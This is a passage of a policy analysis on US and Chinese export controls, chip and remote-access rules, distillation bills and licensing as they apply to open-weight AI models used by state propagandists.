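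The exclusion has a few exceptions, including ones that keep controls on certain encryption software and on files for 3D-printing guns. The gun exception is a useful precedent for people who want to control weights, because it lets BIS keep regulating a file after someone has posted it online.

A similar exception for weights would probably face a free-speech challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. A court might give weights less protection because programmers can exchange ideas by reading source code but not by reading billions of numbers.

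### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has tried to control weights directly only once. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips but also created a control-list entry, 4E091, for model weights. The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. BIS extended it to some weights produced abroad.

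Open-weight models were exempt because their developers had published them. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations would also have been exempt. BIS presumably saw little point in restricting a model when anyone could download one trained with as much computing power.

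The threshold was far above the training compute of the models a propagandist needs. A common estimate of the operations used to train a model is six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, which CopyCop probably used in an altered form, this gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly 1/140 of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered this model even if Meta had kept its weights private.

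On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally remove most of it, including the entry for weights, until 19 November 2026. Unpublished weights are probably still "technology", so sending them to Iran can require a licence, but no entry on the control list specifically covers them.

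### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly treated the use of a hosted model as an export. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Officials were reportedly worried that users could bypass the safeguards and use the models for hacking. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

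The legal basis for applying export controls to chatbot use was weak. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Chatbot users receive a model's answers but not its weights.

Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because distillation lets users extract the model's abilities from its answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, rejects this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. With much work, an expert can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations still don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers should not count as an export of the model just because distillation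 is possible.

Commerce later withdrew the controls after reassessing the risk, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A customer had already sued, but the withdrawal may keep courts from ruling on the question.

A licence requirement covering every foreigner would be a poor tool against propagandists. The Treasury's rules already forbid American providers from serving sanctioned outlets, and the requirement would also exclude the foreign journalists and researchers who expose propaganda.

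### Chips, remote access and distillation

The rule of 19 November 2026 replaced the Diffusion Rule's approach with tighter controls on chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Russia or Iran. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies this as a way to stop companies from renting access abroad to chips they may not import.

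The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, widely used data-centre chips that score about 15,800 each, whereas CopyCop needed a single graphics card.

BIS still controls the export of the chips but not their rental as such, and Congress is considering whether to give it power over both. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled items. A separate Senate version may be narrower, and the think-tank brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from IAPS, criticises its definition of cloud services. The legislation was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote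 Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

The other main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), concerns distillation. It covers only closed American models, since anyone can already copy an open one. Officials would assess attempts to extract these models' abilities and publish a list of those responsible. The bill would also authorise sanctions and placement on BIS's Entity List, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in April, CNAS (2026) reports, and the White House issued a memorandum on the same problem the next day.

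The table shows how these rules and bills stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion for published items | Frees published weights from export rules | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Weights of the largest closed models | Never enforced, now removed |
| November 2026 chip rule | Chips for data centres that serve large customers from arms-embargoed countries | In force |
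| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled items | Passed the House, pending |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Distillation of closed American models | Passed committee, pending |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so lawmakers will have to reintroduce either bill if they do not pass it by then.

None of these measures would forbid anyone to download a Chinese open-weight model. Even the Entity List, which the distillation bill would use, restricts what people supply to a company, not what they download from it. As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on that list over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). It had ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, but that order does not prevent a Russian broadcaster from using the models. Beijing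 condemned the order as discriminatory, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad or transfers the technology behind it.

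According to 荣 (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model would need a licence if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best. BIS chose the same 10^26 figure in 2025. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit some exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on especially sensitive national data.

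The controls would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but would be exempt because its developer has published the full weights. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed two trillion parameters, and their open versions would be exempt for the same reason. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also that large, but it would not be exempt because it is a closed model.

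It is unclear whether the exemption covers future models. A file that has been on a download site since July is already public, but a new model above the thresholds is not public until its developer releases it. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that some releases might need permission. If so, Beijing could decide which Chinese models the rest of the world may download.

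Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and others about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Trivium China Podcast noted at the time that Washington was trying to limit the spread of the same models in the United States.

Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. In the meantime, exporters must register certain transfers. The commerce ministry's stated reasons for the controls include the misuse of AI for malicious software but not propaganda. Beijing has little motive to keep models from Russian or Iranian state media, whose aims in criticising the United States often match its own.

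### How far behind open models are

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If American developers stopped publishing weights, a propagandist who wanted the best open model would lose nothing, because he would already be using a Chinese one.

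The lag also suggests that even a perfect block on hosted models would achieve little. A propagandist shut out of every closed model would have a comparable open one about three months later. That delay hardly matters to a newsroom that rewrites wire copy, because much older models are good enough for the task.

Raschka's figure comes from benchmark scores, which mostly measure skills such as coding, mathematics and answering difficult questions. It may not hold for translating or rewriting news.

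The best open models are also hard to run on one's own hardware. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up at least a terabyte and needs 13 or more data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Thirteen chips would cost about $390,000, assuming $30,000 each. A ministry could afford that, but American export rules make the chips harder to buy in Moscow or Tehran. A contractor would more likely use a smaller model, or rent the large one from a hosting company that could read the contractor's requests.

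### What sanctioned companies have built

At least one sanctioned Russian company has built a large language model on foreign open weights. T-Bank, which the EU and the United States put under blocking sanctions in 2023, when it was called Tinkoff, has released Russian-language models named T-lite and T-pro. According to the bank's documentation, T-pro 2.0 is built on Qwen 3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Earlier versions used Qwen 2.5.

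This is strong evidence because T-Bank had no obvious reason to invent a foreign origin for its product. Developers can also check such a claim by comparing the two models' structure and weights. The bank needed no contract with Alibaba, which had released the Qwen weights under a licence that lets anyone alter and redistribute them.

Sberbank, the largest Russian bank and also under American blocking sanctions, has taken a different route, describing its GigaChat 3 models as trained from scratch. Training from scratch costs much more, but it lets the state avoid depending on foreign developers for the next version.

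Iranian developers have also adapted foreign models. The company PartAI made Dorna by training Meta's Llama 3 further on Persian text. The American embargo restricts what Meta may supply to anyone in Iran, but PartAI could get the weights without Meta's help. Dorna is evidence of what an Iranian company can do, but much weaker evidence about the government, which has announced plans for its own national AI platform.

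None of these models was designed for propaganda, and a bank is more likely to want one for customer service. But a state broadcaster could adapt a model in the same way, as Dougan wanted to do with Llama and TASS articles. Kamińska and Klynina's results for the Russian version of Gemma showed that further training in a national language does not automatically bring a model closer to that state's views.

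### Restricting future releases

Some advocates would extend export controls to future open-weight releases. When the Diffusion Rule came out in January 2025, Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) reported that groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted controls to go further and account for open-source models.

Their best argument is that publication cannot be undone. A developer who keeps a model closed for another six months can still publish it later, but can't take it back after publishing too early. In August 2024, for example, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from its Hugging Face page. Other users soon re-uploaded it there, and the removal couldn't affect copies already on people's computers.

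Restrictions on new open models would have a limited effect on propaganda that existing models can already produce. If the United States and China both banned new open releases from January 2027 and everyone obeyed, open models would be about three months behind closed ones at the start and 15 months behind a year later. A broadcaster that translates and shortens news items would still have every model it uses today. The ban would matter more for agents that run fake accounts for weeks without supervision, because open models probably can't yet do this reliably.

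Such a ban would need both the American and Chinese governments, because a propagandist would lose little if only one acted. If only the United States acted, the best open models would remain available, and developers in other countries would have even more reason to build on Chinese ones. If only China acted, users would fall back on American models that are about three months older.

A threshold based on computing power would also miss many useful models. Improvements in training let small models do what only large ones could before, so a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations could already be adequate for propaganda. A threshold low enough to cover CopyCop's model would also cover a great many university projects.

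### Licences and download sites

Another option is to make the sites that distribute models responsible for them. In 2023, David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, made a similar case about image models that could produce child abuse material, calling for sites to stop distributing versions without safeguards. For propaganda, this would mean removing uncensored models and perhaps refusing uploads from sanctioned entities.

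Download sites are a sensible place to intervene because there are few of them and most developers want to be on the largest. A site can delete a file within minutes, without an order from a court in Moscow. Deletion would inconvenience casual users most, since a contractor with some technical skill could find a copy elsewhere or remove a model's refusals himself.

It is hard for a site to decide which models to remove because it can see a model's name and description but not what people do with it after downloading it. Icard and colleagues used two uncensored versions of Llama to investigate CopyCop, and a ban on such models would have hindered that research. A ban would also leave ordinary models available, and several of the unaltered models in InfoOps Bench complied with most requests to spread state claims.

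Uploads by sanctioned companies are an easier target. T-Bank has published its models on Hugging Face, an American company. The exemption for informational materials may protect this hosting, so the site may not have to remove the models. If it removed them, T-Bank would lose some publicity and foreign users but would still have the models.

Licence terms restrain a sanctioned user even less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Meta's stricter licence for Llama 3 requires users to obey trade laws, and its attached policy forbids disinformation, but CopyCop probably used an altered Llama anyway. Meta could in theory sue, but a Russian court is unlikely to help an American company against a GRU-funded operation, and an American court's judgment would be hard to collect in Moscow.

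These licence terms are more useful against companies that have assets and customers to lose. For example, a threat from Meta could persuade a cloud company in Amsterdam that rents out Llama to drop a propaganda outlet. Developers could write licences that require hosts to check their customers.

Stricter licence terms might also create a legal problem for developers. Published items are exempt from American export rules only if people may pass them on without restriction. A licence that forbade redistribution to sanctioned entities might not meet this condition, and the weights would then fall under the rules again. A developer who tried to keep a model from Iran could therefore face more legal risk than one who did not.

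### Controlling chips and cloud access instead

Supporters of chip controls argue that governments should control the hardware, which nobody can copy. The sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act hold this view, as does Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), the group urged senators to pass the bill, mainly because it believes a company barred from buying an advanced chip should not be able to rent it through the cloud.

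There is some evidence that such controls slow the developers of open models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. With a 12-month gap, its newest model would be six months old on average, up from three. A propagandist waiting for better Chinese models would wait about three months longer, assuming that other Chinese developers slowed down too.

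This forecast is limited as evidence because Moonshot benefits if people believe the controls threaten its business. That belief could help the company win government support or an exemption. The forecast could also be wrong if Moonshot finds other chips.

Limits on distillation could add to the delay. FDD Action argues that Chinese companies use distillation to get around chip controls, copying an American model's abilities when they lack the computing power to develop them. The volume of requests that Anthropic reported suggests that Chinese developers value the technique highly. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports action against large-scale theft but warns that the House bill could discourage legitimate research.

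Chip and distillation controls probably have the best chance of widening the gap between open and closed models, because they don't depend on recalling models that have already been released. They do almost nothing about propaganda written with existing models. Chip controls might stop a ministry from running Kimi K3 on its own machines, but not from running an eight-billion-parameter model on a gaming card bought in a shop.

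### Keeping weights open

The American government has mostly favoured open weights. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, recommended monitoring the risks of open models but not restricting the models for the time being. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models. Zhou describes efforts to strengthen American open-weight models as part of Washington's response to Chinese competition.

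Work on propaganda itself strongly supports the argument that open weights help research. Icard and colleagues' study of CopyCop and Olejnik and colleagues' simulated campaign both relied on open models. The provider of a closed model might have blocked such a simulation or changed the model halfway through. Open weights also let developers build models for languages that large companies neglect, and let small firms compete without paying an American provider for every request.

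The argument about influence is more speculative. If American companies stopped publishing weights, developers in Africa or Latin America would probably build on Chinese models. Thousands of products might then inherit those models' tendency to avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square killings, which could help Beijing more than any network of fake accounts. But developers can retrain an open model to discuss such topics, and Chinese models differ in how much they avoid them. Wide use of a model also doesn't necessarily mean that it shapes users' opinions.

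Supporters of openness sometimes understate its harms. An American open model is as available to RT as to a university. For generating text, one more release probably adds little harm at present, because propagandists can already choose among many adequate models. But the first release of a model with an ability that no open model yet has, such as running hundreds of convincing accounts for months, would give propagandists something new.
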